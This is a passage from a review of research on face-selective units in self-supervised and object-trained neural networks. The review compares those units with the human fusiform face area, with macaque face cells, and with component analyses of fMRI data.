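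Training without labels still involves some human guidance, though none of it is specific to faces. Whoever chooses the distortions decides which differences the network should ignore, and Zbontar and colleagues found that their method did worse when they left out some distortions. ImageNet photographs also tend to have one main subject, so two crops of the same photograph usually show parts of the same thing.

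### Four kinds of unit in one network

Prince and colleagues trained an AlexNet on ImageNet with Barlow Twins and searched every layer with their localiser. They found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Face units had an average t value of 9.3, equivalent to a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The averages for the other three kinds were between 7.4 and 8.9. Selective units were more common and more selective in later layers.

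The only objects in the greyscale localiser were cars and guitars, so a face unit might have been selective only by comparison with those. Trained units, unlike untrained ones, kept their preferences on the colour pictures, which showed many kinds of object. This suggests that their selectivity did not depend on the comparison with cars and guitars.

Barlow Twins never compares one photograph with another, so it is arguably not contrastive. Prince and colleagues argue that it has the same effect, because outputs that aren't redundant end up distinguishing the photographs. They also trained an AlexNet with a method that does compare photographs. It makes the network's outputs for five altered copies of a photograph similar to each other and different from its outputs for photographs it saw recently. This network developed all four kinds of unit, though fewer for bodies. An ordinary AlexNet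 trained with object labels also developed all four. The result therefore doesn't require labels or depend on one particular training method.

### Lesions, dogs and seat belts

Finding the units doesn't show that the network uses them, so Prince and colleagues froze the trained network and added a readout that classified pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They trained the readout with a penalty for using many connections, which brought 85% of its weights close to zero and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The correct label was among the readout's top five predictions for 61.5% of pictures. They then lesioned all the face units and, without retraining, measured the drop in accuracy for each category.

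On the ten worst-hit categories, accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 points. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy on those categories by 2.4 points. The researchers used half of the test pictures to choose the ten categories and the other half to measure the damage, so picking the worst results doesn't explain the large drop. Removing equal numbers of random units caused no meaningful differences between categories. Dobs's network showed a similar division after training on identities, but this network had no separate face task.

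ImageNet categories that activated the face units more strongly before the lesion also lost more accuracy after it (a correlation of −0.61). Part of this comes from the network's design, because a unit with a response of zero passes nothing on to the next layer, so silencing it cannot affect pictures that didn't activate it. But strongly active units could have been redundant, and the lost accuracy shows that these units, as a group, were not.

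ImageNet has no face category, so the readout could not show whether the lesioned network had become worse at detecting human faces. The most impaired categories included several dog breeds, along with "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. Prince and colleagues say the dog breeds were affected because recognising a breed relies heavily on facial features.

That explanation is reasonable, but it changes what the term "face unit" means. The localiser compared human faces with bodies, scenes, objects and words, so a unit that responds to the head of any mammal would count as a face unit. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so features for dogs' heads are far more useful to a network than features for people's. Some of the units may be dog-face units that also respond to humans. The seat belts and cradles fit a different explanation,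 which Yosinski and colleagues gave for their face channel, that a person's face is a clue to what else is in the picture. Prince and colleagues removed all the face units together, so each explanation could be true of some of the units.

A localiser that included close-ups of dogs and cats would help to separate the two. It would also help to remove only the units that respond much more to people than to dogs, then check whether performance still drops on seat belts and recovers on breeds. For now, the lesions show that the units matter to the network but give little reason to think that it treats humans as a separate category.

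The name "word units" has a similar problem. Removing these units impaired the recognition of insects, as well as padlocks, wallets and dust jackets. Text is scarce in ImageNet, and thin dark lines on a pale background could be letters or an insect's legs.

### Predicting the fusiform face area

To compare the network with the brain, Prince and colleagues used fMRI recordings of eight people looking at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. They predicted the response at each location in a brain region from a weighted sum of the responses of the network's units, fitting the weights on 1,000 photographs and testing them on 515 others. They used only face units for the FFA and only scene units for a scene region. No weight could be negative, and a penalty kept most of them at zero.

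The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.58 for the FFA, 0.69 for a scene region, 0.48 for a body region and 0.28 for a word region. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation in the FFA's responses across photographs. The researchers also trained an AlexNet to identify 3,372 people and used its whole layers to predict the FFA's responses, under the same limits on the weights. This network was good at telling people apart, but the correlation between its predictions and the FFA's responses was only 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

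Prince and colleagues report a special match between face units and the FFA, but it appears only when the regression weights are non-negative and sparse. When they lifted this restriction, units of every kind predicted every region reasonably well. Ordinary regression can give scene units a negative weight. Since a photograph of an empty street excites scene units and hardly excites the FFA, these units can then predict the FFA quite well despite having no preference for faces.

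They defend this choice by arguing that ordinary regression can mix and invert a network's units until they no longer resemble the originals. A test of whether single units behave like patches of cortex should therefore leave the units mostly unchanged. That is a fair argument, but someone who thinks the brain reads information from a whole population of cells would have no reason to accept the restriction.

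The identity network's poor result is also easy to over-interpret, because it may partly reflect the choice of photographs. In photographs of everyday scenes, much of the variation in the FFA's response probably depends on whether a face is present and how large it is, but the identity network was trained only on faces and never had to distinguish them from other objects. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their network predicts how the FFA's response differs from one face to another. However, they cite recordings from 33 patients in which an ImageNet network matched face-selective cells better than an identity network did, even when all the pictures showed faces, so the choice of photographs may not fully explain the result.

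They predict that contrastive learning on many faces and many objects would produce a network that can also tell people apart without identity labels. Such a network would directly answer Dobs's experiment, but they don't test the prediction.

### Forty conditions from the FFA literature

Neuroscientists know more about the FFA than its preference for faces over cars, and their other findings can also be used to test a network. Janini and Cichy (2025), in *Brain-Aligned Category-Selective Features from Contrastive Learning*, collected 5,152 pictures covering 40 conditions from earlier fMRI papers. They scanned 16 people to see which of the classic effects replicated, then ran the same pictures through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SimCLR.

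Across the 40 conditions, the average response of the network's face units had a rank correlation of 0.75 with that of the human FFA. Both responded more to animals than to inanimate objects, more to curved textures and objects than to straight-edged ones, more to animal faces than to objects, and more to objects that look like faces than to other objects. The network therefore shows something like pareidolia, although it never learned to identify anyone.

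The human FFA responds to cartoon faces and needs only outlines, but the network's face units showed no preference for cartoon faces over objects. Their preference for faces seems to require some of the shading or texture of a real surface.

The network's other failure was that a picture's size affected its responses more than the picture's category did, whereas category had more effect on the FFA in people. Janini and Cichy tested this by showing each picture at 224 pixels across and again at 75. The result is surprising, since SimCLR's random crops constantly vary the size of objects. One possible reason is that cropping can only enlarge part of a photograph, so the network is rarely trained on a whole face that takes up a small part of the image.

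Janini and Cichy's results support the idea that general-purpose learning can produce much of the fusiform face area's behaviour. The networks' failures matter because people can still see a face when it is drawn in ink or is across the room. Janini and Cichy suggest more natural training images, different distortions or additional training on specific tasks as possible remedies.

### What makes face units gather in patches

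As in Dobs's network, the filters in an ordinary convolutional layer have no meaningful arrangement, so they cannot form a face patch. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, gave each unit of a ResNet-18 a position on a flat sheet that stood for the surface of the cortex. They then trained the network on ImageNet to reduce two things together:

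loss = SimCLR loss + 0.25 × spatial loss

The spatial loss is low when units close together on the sheet respond more alike than units far apart. It does not refer to faces or any other category. It stands in for a biological constraint, because connections between brain cells take up space and use energy, and keeping similar cells together should shorten those connections.

After training, a late layer had patches of face units, along with patches for bodies, places, words and objects. The patches did not differ significantly in number or size from those in human brains. Face units lay near body units, as they do in people. Unlike the corresponding human region, though, the layer had object patches and a large central place patch with face patches on either side.

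Margalit and colleagues changed one part of the loss at a time to see what each contributed. Without the spatial loss, the patches disappeared, but the overall pattern of category preferences matched that of the human brain nearly as well as before, with a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 with the spatial loss. An untrained network scored 0.11 to 0.14. Learning to tell images apart therefore produces most of the selectivity, and the spatial loss gathers the selective units into patches.

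The training images matter too. When trained on noise or simple artificial patterns, the network developed maps like those of the primary visual cortex but did not reproduce the organisation of the higher regions.

They also trained a network on object labels instead of SimCLR, with the spatial loss at the same strength, and it developed no patches. Labels may have made its units respond more independently of one another, which would make it harder to arrange them so that neighbours respond alike. Without the spatial loss, the label-trained network scored 77 on a measure of how many independent patterns a layer's responses contain, while the SimCLR network scored 28. A stronger spatial loss might still produce patches in a label-trained network.

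The close match in the number and size of patches is partly a result of tuning, because Margalit and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 by comparing networks with brain data. In support of that choice, several different measures of brain-likeness, including measures from the primary visual cortex, were best at or near 0.25.

Other researchers add the map after training. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* applies one to the features of a deep network, to test whether face and scene regions could be different parts of a single feature space for all objects. When Margalit and colleagues built a map of this type, its patches were about as numerous as in people but too large. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* reports that networks using Margalit and colleagues' own approach reproduce the division between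 animate and inanimate things on the underside of the brain, but not the layout on its side, where the organisation follows what people do with objects.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) describes Topo-Omni, the largest network of this kind so far. The team started with an existing model that handles images, sound and text, placed all its layers on one continuous sheet, and trained it further on about 4,500 videos with a spatial loss. A cluster of 339 face units appeared in the part that processes images. Across ten kinds of picture, the cluster's average responses correlated at 0.88 with those of the human FFA.

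Suppressing the top 10% of face units almost eliminated the model's ability to report a face but left its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely unaffected. Artificially activating 15% of the face units made the model report a face for nearly every picture. These tests are stronger than Prince's lesions in one respect, because "face" is one of the model's possible outputs, so the effect doesn't have to be inferred from results on dogs and seat belts.

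Topo-Omni, however, is weak evidence about learning without labels. The original model was trained on text as well as images, and that data almost certainly paired the word "face" with pictures of faces. A version that AlKhamissi and colleagues trained without the spatial loss matched the human response profiles about equally well, which agrees with Margalit's finding that the spatial loss isn't the source of the selectivity. The units' preference for faces was also slight. Their d′ of 0.36 means that, if responses followed bell curves, a random face would produce a stronger response than a random non-face only about 60% of the time.

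### The view from a baby's head

ImageNet's photographs are quite unlike what a baby sees. They are sharp and well framed, and they show thousands of different people and a large number of dogs, whereas a baby sees a few people repeatedly, often at close range. If face units depend on the training images, as the deprivation experiments suggest, results from networks trained on ImageNet may not apply to babies.

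The SAYCam dataset contains roughly 500 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained a separate network on each child's video. They cut the video into episodes of nearly five minutes and trained each network to predict which episode a frame came from. With only a linear classifier added, the networks distinguished everyday categories such as cars, chairs and cats well, and sometimes better than a network trained on ImageNet.

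Orhan and colleagues measured the selectivity of single features with a difference-over-sum ratio and found that most were not very selective for any one category. The exceptions they show preferred car seats, computers and floors. They had dropped "mom" from the test set because the child's mother appeared in so many more frames than most other things that she would have unbalanced it, so they could not have found a feature for her.

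Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained larger networks on the same footage by hiding 90% of each clip and having the network fill in the hidden part. Training on one child's footage prepared a network to recognise actions about as well as training on a similar amount of YouTube video. They tested the networks on recognising actions and objects, but reported no localiser test for faces.

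No published study seems to have tested for face units in a network trained on infant video, although Prince and colleagues mention the infant-video dataset SAYCam as a way to study how training images shape selectivity. The test would only require running a standard localiser on existing networks.

The result is hard to predict. Babies see faces often, which should favour face units. But the children in SAYCam saw the same few people in many episodes, so a mother's face does little to identify the episode a frame belongs to, whereas a car seat helps a lot. A network that learns by telling episodes apart might therefore rely less on faces than one trained on ImageNet, where a new face usually means a new photograph. The training method also matters because ordinary contrastive learning did worse than the episode task on this footage in all of the 2020 tests. Orhan and colleagues suspect that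 contrastive learning doesn't suit long videos, in which frames far apart in time can look alike.

The recordings start at six months, so even a clear result would not explain the face response that Kosakowski's study found near the site of the FFA in younger infants. To test whether ordinary visual experience could produce a response that early, researchers would need to train a network on footage from the first weeks of life.

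## Comparing network face units with the primate brain

A network unit and a brain region can both pass a face localiser and still respond very differently to dogs, hats or a person seen from behind. Prince and colleagues predicted much of the FFA's response from a self-supervised network's face units, but they first fitted the units' weights to the brain data. A stricter test is to skip the fitting and check whether the units selected by the localiser respond to new pictures similarly to the matching brain region.

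### Thirty-five networks and eight brains

In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, a presentation at the Vision Sciences Society's May meeting, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) used a standard human fMRI localiser to look for units selective for faces, scenes, bodies or words in 35 networks. All the trained networks had robust category-selective units, and the untrained ones did not. The researchers then compared the units' responses to 515 photographs of everyday scenes with those of nine category-selective regions in eight people.

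A univariate comparison between the network units and the brain averages activity over a whole region, so that each photograph gets one number, and correlates these numbers across photographs. A multivariate comparison keeps the pattern of activity within the region. Comparisons between different people's brains serve as a yardstick. The table gives the median correlations.

| | Brain with brain | Network with brain |
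|---|---|---|
| Average response of a region (univariate) | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Pattern within a region (multivariate) | 0.47 | 0.21 |

No network reached the brain-to-brain level in either test. The networks came fairly close on average responses, but their correlation on patterns was less than half the human correlation.

The correlation between two people's brain scans is also a more lenient standard than it looks. Noise in both scans lowers it, whereas a network's responses contain no measurement noise. If two people's regions carried the same signal with equal amounts of noise, and their scans correlated at 0.71, a noise-free copy of that signal would correlate with either scan at √0.71, or about 0.84. The network's real shortfall is therefore probably larger than the table suggests. But two people have similar anatomy and years of similar experience, so a network could fall well short of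 this standard and still have learned about faces in a similar way.

The specific mismatches are more informative than the averages. The human FFA responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, but the networks' face units respond differently to the two. The direction of that difference helps test the suspicion that many face units in networks trained on ImageNet are really dog-head detectors, since a preference for human faces would count against it.

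The other two mismatches also involve people. The parahippocampal place area, a scene-selective region, responds less to a scene when there are people in it, but the networks' scene units do not. Attention may explain the difference, since human viewers tend to look at the people. The networks' body units are also more sensitive to clothing than the extrastriate body area, a body-selective region. A network trained on ImageNet has to distinguish many categories of clothing, which a brain may not need to do.

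Dipani and Ratan Murty also used lesions to test whether networks resemble the brain because of their selective units. The units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in the category-selective regions. This casts some doubt on Prince's claim of a special match between face units and the FFA, which already depended on restricting how the units' responses could be combined.

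### What a face cell's response to a clock reveals

An fMRI comparison cannot show what a single face cell responds to. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, recorded how neural sites in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of non-face objects. Researchers usually ignore these responses because they are weak. But some objects excited a site more than others, and the pattern of these responses predicted how face-selective the site was.

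Features from deep networks trained on general objects explained the relationship, but colour, simple shape properties and features from networks trained to classify faces did not.

Vinken and colleagues interpret this with the idea of an object space. A network describes each picture by a list of feature values, which gives the picture a position in a space with one dimension per feature. A cell has a preferred direction, or axis, in that space, and its response depends on how far along the axis a picture lies:

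r = c · f

Here f is the list of feature values and c is the list of weights the cell gives them. Suppose there are only two features and a cell weights them 0.8 and 0.6. A face with values of 2 and 1.5 produces a response of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.5. A clock with values of 1.5 and 0.2 produces 1.32, and a pencil with values of −1 and −0.5 produces −1.1, measured from the cell's baseline. Any localiser that compares faces with pencils would classify the cell as face-selective, although the cell computes the same weighted sum for faces and clocks.

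On this account, a face cell is simply a cell whose axis points towards the part of object space where faces lie. That would explain why a cell's responses to objects contained information about its tuning that its responses to faces did not. Faces lie close together in the space, so responses to them give little information about how the cell behaves elsewhere.

This account also fits the older finding by Földiák and colleagues that cells fall into two groups, predominantly face-selective or not. If faces lie far from most other things in the representational space, a cell tuned to their direction will respond much more to faces than to anything else, even though its responses to objects are graded.

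This counts against a dedicated face code, in which face cells measure features that only faces have. It also makes the comparison with networks more natural, because a unit in an object-trained network is a direction in much the same kind of space. But it does not explain why the cells cluster in patches. It also does not show that faces are unimportant in learning the space, since the images used to train networks on "general objects" usually include many faces in the background.

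### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

If each face cell has a single axis, calculating it from responses to faces or to objects should give the same result. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested this in three macaques. They recorded from two face patches, one halfway along the temporal lobe and one further forward, while the monkeys looked at 1,392 objects and, in the main experiment, 1,525 human faces. Each picture appeared for 150 milliseconds. They described each picture with 60 numbers derived from AlexNet's first fully connected layer, then fitted one axis to a cell's responses to objects and another to its responses to faces.

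Averaged over most of the response, a cell's face and object axes were almost unrelated. The object axes of different cells all pointed roughly towards the faces, as Vinken's account predicts, but the face axes pointed in many different directions. A cell's face axis explained none of the variation in its responses to objects, and its object axis explained none for faces.

Shi and colleagues then split the responses into 20 ms windows. Between 50 and 100 ms after a picture appeared, the face axis and the object axis were aligned. At about 100 ms the face axis changed direction, while the object axis stayed the same. In 62% of the cells in the middle patch, the face axis reversed along the two main dimensions of the space. The change took less than 20 ms and happened at about the same time across the population.

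At first, a face cell behaves as Vinken and colleagues describe, firing more strongly the more a picture has of the features that distinguish faces from other things. It then switches, firing less to those shared features and becoming sensitive to details such as the distance between the eyes. Tsao and Livingstone had allowed that the same cells might both detect and identify faces, and it now looks as if they detect first and identify afterwards.

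To test whether the later code is useful, the researchers reconstructed faces from the cells' activity and used a face-recognition network to check whether each reconstruction was closest to the right person. Early responses gave better results when only a few cells were used, but late responses were better with many cells. A decoder trained on early activity failed completely on late activity, and vice versa, so the switch is more than a change in signal strength.

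Strong firing alone does not seem to trigger the switch either. Pictures of headless animal bodies excited the cells more than some faces did but caused no switch, while degraded pictures of faces caused it even though the cells responded weakly.

The switch may not reflect a move from detection to identification. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that it could also reflect a change in perceptual organisation or in conscious experience (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, 2026). It is also unclear how specific the mechanism is to faces. Many neurons outside the face patches changed their axes for the things they preferred, though usually less strongly and less consistently. Switching may therefore be general to this part of the cortex, even if the later code is specific to faces.

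### Why AlexNet cannot switch

AlexNet is a feedforward network, so an image passes through its layers only once, and a unit's response to that image cannot change over time.

Shi and colleagues ran their analysis on AlexNet's own units and found that face and object axes were correlated. This result was guaranteed because they had built the space from those same units, which gives each unit a single axis. The control shows that their method does not create a difference between axes where none exists, but it provides little evidence about what other networks can do. A feedforward network could detect faces in one layer and use the result to control how a later layer processes facial details, but a single unit could not do both jobs in succession.

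To reproduce the reversal, a network needs recurrent connections, through which units keep influencing one another after their first response. The timing in the monkeys suggests that such connections within each patch are responsible. The reversal came later in the forward patch than in the middle one, so signals returning from the forward patch are unlikely to have caused it. Shi and colleagues also built a small recurrent model in which units inhibit one another, and it reproduced the reversal. Doris Tsao, the senior researcher, told The Transmitter that the team does not yet have "clinching evidence" for a local cause.

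A recurrent network trained without labels might also develop the switch, so an inborn face code may not be necessary. To test this, researchers could train such a network, identify its face units with a localiser and track their axes over time. For now, an ordinary face unit can resemble a face cell in at most one phase of the cell's response. fMRI is poorly suited to detecting this difference because scans of the FFA sum blood flow over several seconds, which blends the phases together.

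### Objects that look like faces

Researchers can also use the switch to test whether a face patch treats a particular picture as a face. Shi and colleagues scored individual pictures by how much the ranking of the cells' responses reversed over time. The reversals were robust for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces, and weaker for objects that look like faces. According to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, the team plans to show viewers ambiguous pictures and have them report what they see. Tsao predicts that the switch will occur whenever the viewer sees a face, including one in an electrical outlet.

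Pareidolia is one of the more appealing similarities between networks and brains. Janini and Cichy found that face units in a self-supervised network preferred face-like objects to other objects, as the human FFA does. But *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* suggests that this preference need not be a response to a face-like arrangement. The experimenters recorded from 371 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques while showing them 100 face-like objects, each with a matched object of the same kind that did not look like a face. Some sites responded more to the face-like objects, but the cells encoded the objects' parts more than their face-like arrangement.

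A network unit and a monkey's face cell might both respond to an electrical outlet because it has round, dark parts. That would still be a similarity, but in how they respond to objects.

### Faces and bodies

Faces normally appear with bodies, but a localiser shows the two separately. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that when two macaques viewed natural photographs instead, their face cells also responded to the part of a picture where a body implied there should be a face, even when something else was there.

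van Dyck and Dobs (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, asked whether object-trained networks also link the two. They used an AlexNet trained on Ecoset, an image collection meant to be closer than ImageNet to what people encounter. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to every other category in the localiser, including bodies. It counted as mixed if it preferred both faces and bodies to everything else. Face units made up as much as 12% of a layer, while body units and mixed units each reached about 2%.

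The units kept their preferences on a new set of pictures, but they now lay along a continuum from face to body with no clear gaps. The earlier separation into distinct groups had come partly from the rule used to select the units. Vinken and colleagues found something similar in monkeys, where selectivity also varied by degree.

The mixed units carried information about both faces and bodies. A classifier given their responses told 100 people apart better than one given body units, and it distinguished body parts such as arms and legs better than one given face units. When van Dyck and Dobs used the units to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs of people, face units added most to the predictions in face areas, body units added most in body areas, and mixed units added about equally in both. Like Prince and colleagues, they allowed only positive weights and kept most of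 them at zero, so it is again unclear how much of the match depends on that restriction.

They suggest that mixed units may help to combine a face and a body into a whole person, though the units' precise role is unclear. The units may instead be responding to smooth, curved surfaces, which faces and bare limbs share but few of the localiser's other pictures have. The monkeys' response to a missing face is harder to explain this way, because it depends on where the body is. Researchers could look for the same response in a network by hiding the faces in photographs of people and checking whether face units respond at the positions where the faces should be.

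### Which human effects need face training

Besides showing the inversion effect, people are worse at telling apart faces from races they have seen less of. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) looked for these effects in networks trained to identify people, to name objects, or both to name objects and to detect faces. They gave the last kind as much experience with faces as the networks trained to identify people.

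Only the networks trained to identify people showed the hallmarks of human face recognition; those that saw just as many faces but learned only to detect them did not. Most of the face units described so far come from networks that were not trained to tell people apart. Such networks can have units that prefer faces and still lack these hallmarks.

The inversion results for Baek's untrained units and Xu's face-deprived channels concern how strongly units respond, not how accurately a network tells people apart, and a network can show an inversion effect in either one without the other.

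Dobs and colleagues also showed that the effects are not specific to faces. A network trained to distinguish cars did worse on inverted cars, and networks trained on inverted faces did worse on upright ones. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) cites a similar human case, a person born with an upside-down head orientation who detects and recognises inverted faces better than upright ones.

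Guy and colleagues then measured how the effects grow with experience. They trained 1,224 VGG-16 networks on photographs of White adults, varying the number of people from 2 to 1,000 and the number of pictures of each from 1 to 300. They tested the networks on new pairs of photographs. The score was the probability that a network represented a pair showing one person as more similar than a pair showing two people, with chance at 0.5. With fewer than ten training pictures, the networks did about equally well on White and Asian faces. With tens of thousands, they scored 0.175 higher on White faces. Performance on inverted faces levelled off early while performance on upright faces kept rising, roughly as it does in children as they grow up.

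The networks in this study trained only on White faces, so part of the gap could come from the Asian test pairs being harder. The small gap at the start of training doesn't rule this out, because networks that have learned very little will do badly on both sets. Training the same networks on Asian faces would show whether the Asian pairs are harder.

Together, the two studies support the conclusion that experience of telling faces apart is sufficient for these effects in artificial systems, with no built-in face template. Guy and colleagues go too far in concluding that experience alone is sufficient. Every training picture was labeled with the person's identity, and the networks were trained only to predict that label. In the 2023 experiment, matched experience of faces without this task did not produce the effects.

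### Judging how alike two faces look

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) found in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* that object-trained networks can be surprisingly good models of how people see faces. They asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, six pairs at a time. They then tested how well six VGG-16 networks, each with different training, predicted the order.

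No network did significantly better than any other on pairs of random computer-rendered faces seen from the front. So the researchers also generated "controversial" pairs, designed to make the networks disagree as much as possible, and these separated the networks much better.

Over all the conditions, three networks tied for first: one trained to identify people from photographs, one trained on inverse rendering (recovering the three-dimensional shape, surface, pose and lighting that produced an image), and one trained only to name the objects in ImageNet. On randomly chosen photorealistic faces, however, the identity network beat all the others.

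This is consistent with the 2023 results. Judging which of two pairs of faces looks more different is easier than recognising a stranger from a new angle, and features learned from objects may be good enough for it. The comparison also favours the networks, since Guo and colleagues used whichever of a network's 16 layers best predicted the other participants' judgments. The best layer varied with the kind of face, so no single layer corresponds to how people judge faces. All six networks fell well short of the noise ceiling, the best score possible given how much people disagree with one another and with themselves.

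The study has no untrained VGG-16, so it can't show how much of the object network's success came from training.

### From likeness to shared causes

On Guo's random faces, networks with quite different training made indistinguishable predictions, and the differences appeared only with pictures chosen to expose them. This calls for caution throughout the comparison between networks and the brain. A localiser can also fail to separate different kinds of unit, since a dog-head detector, a detector of round outlines and a cell whose response is about to start distinguishing individuals can all pass it.

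The best-supported similarity between networks and brains is fairly modest. Features learned from photographs of all kinds of things give faces a region of their own and describe the early responses of face cells well. The similarity is weaker for patterns within a region, and it does not hold for the later part of a face cell's response. Networks resemble the brain in face recognition only when they have been trained to tell individuals apart.

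Good prediction is weak evidence of a shared cause, because a network and a brain can pick up the same regularity in photographs by different means. Changing the same thing in both is a better test. Networks trained on inverted faces and the person with an inverted head orientation make a convincing comparison, because in both, the usual advantage for upright faces shifted to the orientation that experience had made familiar. The human evidence comes from only one person, but it is hard to explain if the preference for upright faces is fixed at birth. Face deprivation should provide another comparison, but Xu's and Baek's results conflict on how ordinary training affects face units.

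## Searches that do not name a category in advance

A localiser finds face units because its stimuli include faces. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for a daisy-like flower in random networks when they tested for them, but researchers don't take this as evidence that daisies are a special category in those networks. Finding a face unit therefore can't show whether faces are a distinctive category in the network or just one that researchers chose to test.

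To avoid choosing a category in advance, researchers can show a brain or a network thousands of varied photographs, break the responses into a few components, and only then check which photographs drive each component. If the system does not respond to faces in a special way, no component should be specific to faces.

### Splitting a table into components

The method that most of these studies use is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Suppose three units respond to four photographs like this (the numbers are invented):

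| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Dinner party | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pizza | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Bowl of fruit | 0 | 2 | 6 |

NMF looks for two smaller tables, R and W, that contain no negative numbers and give the original table when multiplied:

responses ≈ R × W

R holds each photograph's value on each component, and W holds the weight of each component in each unit. Two components are enough here. The first component's values for the four photographs are 3, 2, 0 and 0, and the second's are 0, 1, 3 and 2. The first component's weights in units A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 1 and 3. Unit B's response to the dinner party, for example, is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

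The program has no information about what the pictures show. A person looking at the results would call the first component "faces" and the second "food". Unit B, which seems unselective, is an equal mixture of the two. Such mixtures matter for brain scans because each point in a scan (a voxel) pools a very large number of neurons that may respond most to different things.

If negative numbers were allowed, many other pairs of tables would fit equally well, including some with a component for "faces minus food". Excluding them suits brain data because neurons in this part of the cortex mostly respond to a picture by firing more. But this is still an assumption, and researchers also choose the photographs, set the number of components and name them, so "hypothesis-free" is too strong a description of the method.

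### Faces and food in the human brain

In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) applied NMF to fMRI responses from the underside of the visual cortex, the region that includes the FFA. The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each saw thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. A statistical criterion favoured about 20 components per person, and five of these recurred reliably across people. From most to least consistent, the five responded to scenes, faces, food, text and bodies.

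A face component therefore emerges from human brain data even when the search does not specify faces in advance, though a scene component emerges slightly more consistently. The face component had its highest weights in the FFA and other known face regions.

The food component was a surprise because Kanwisher had tested for a food response in 1999 and rejected the idea. Pictures of food tend to have warm colours, curves and rich textures, but after the researchers removed the influence of such features, the component's response still correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings of how prominent the food was. They also built a model that predicts the component's response to any picture and ran ImageNet's 1.2 million training images through it. The 1,000 pictures with the highest predicted response all contained food, even in greyscale.

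Earlier studies probably missed the response to food because the cells that respond to it share voxels with other cells, as in unit B. The component's correlation with the food ratings was 0.53, but the voxels that contributed most to the component averaged only 0.41. There was no such gap for faces, which helps explain why a simple localiser was enough to find the FFA.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, also found two food-selective regions in eight people. Researchers still dispute what these regions respond to. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* argues that they respond to food as one kind of graspable object. Khosla and colleagues found no component for tools, but they searched only the underside of the cortex, and the tool responses may lie more on its side. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical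 Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* (Adeli, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer search that did find regions with preferences such as tool use, as well as the familiar ones for faces, places and words.

A component could also appear because the photographs contain many examples of one thing. Khosla and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis on a subset with equal numbers of pictures from nine categories: faces, food, aeroplanes, clocks, horses, elephants, giraffes, trucks and motorcycles. They found components for faces and food, but none as selective for the other seven categories. They had chosen food pictures that looked unlike one another, which should have made a food component harder to find.

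This is good evidence that the face component does not come from the choice of test pictures. It doesn't explain why the brain has one. The participants had seen faces and food every day of their lives but had rarely seen giraffes, so the component may come from experience.

### The same search in networks

Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain with DNN Models*, ran this kind of search on networks trained without labels, using contrastive learning on Ecoset, an image collection meant to resemble what people encounter. They then applied NMF to the networks' responses to natural photographs. Three of the components were selective, one each to places, faces and food, and correlated at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 with the matching components that Khosla and colleagues had found in the brain.

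The network, trained without labels or a face template, had a face component even though the search did not specify faces in advance. Its correlation of 0.6 with the brain component accounts for a little over a third of the variation in that component's responses. Zheng and colleagues report no components for bodies or text, although the brain has components for both.

Researchers can also judge a component by comparing it with people's ratings of how prominent faces, places or food are in each picture. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, did this with brain data from four people in the same dataset and found the same five kinds of component on the underside of the cortex.

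| Component | Brain: correlation with ratings (Marvi and colleagues) | Network: correlation with ratings (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Places | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| Food | 0.60 | 0.5 |

In the brain, the prominence of faces accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in the face component, and no other component follows its category so closely. In the network, it accounts for about a quarter, the same as for food. The two studies may not have used exactly the same pictures, so small differences between their results mean little, but this difference is large. The network has a face component, but it does not stand out from the other components as the brain's seems to.

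Zheng and colleagues also changed the training images. A network trained on greyscale images largely kept its selectivity for faces and places but lost its selectivity for food, which makes sense if the network recognises food mostly by colour. A network trained on objects cut out from their backgrounds developed no robust selectivity for faces, places or food, although it categorised images about as well.

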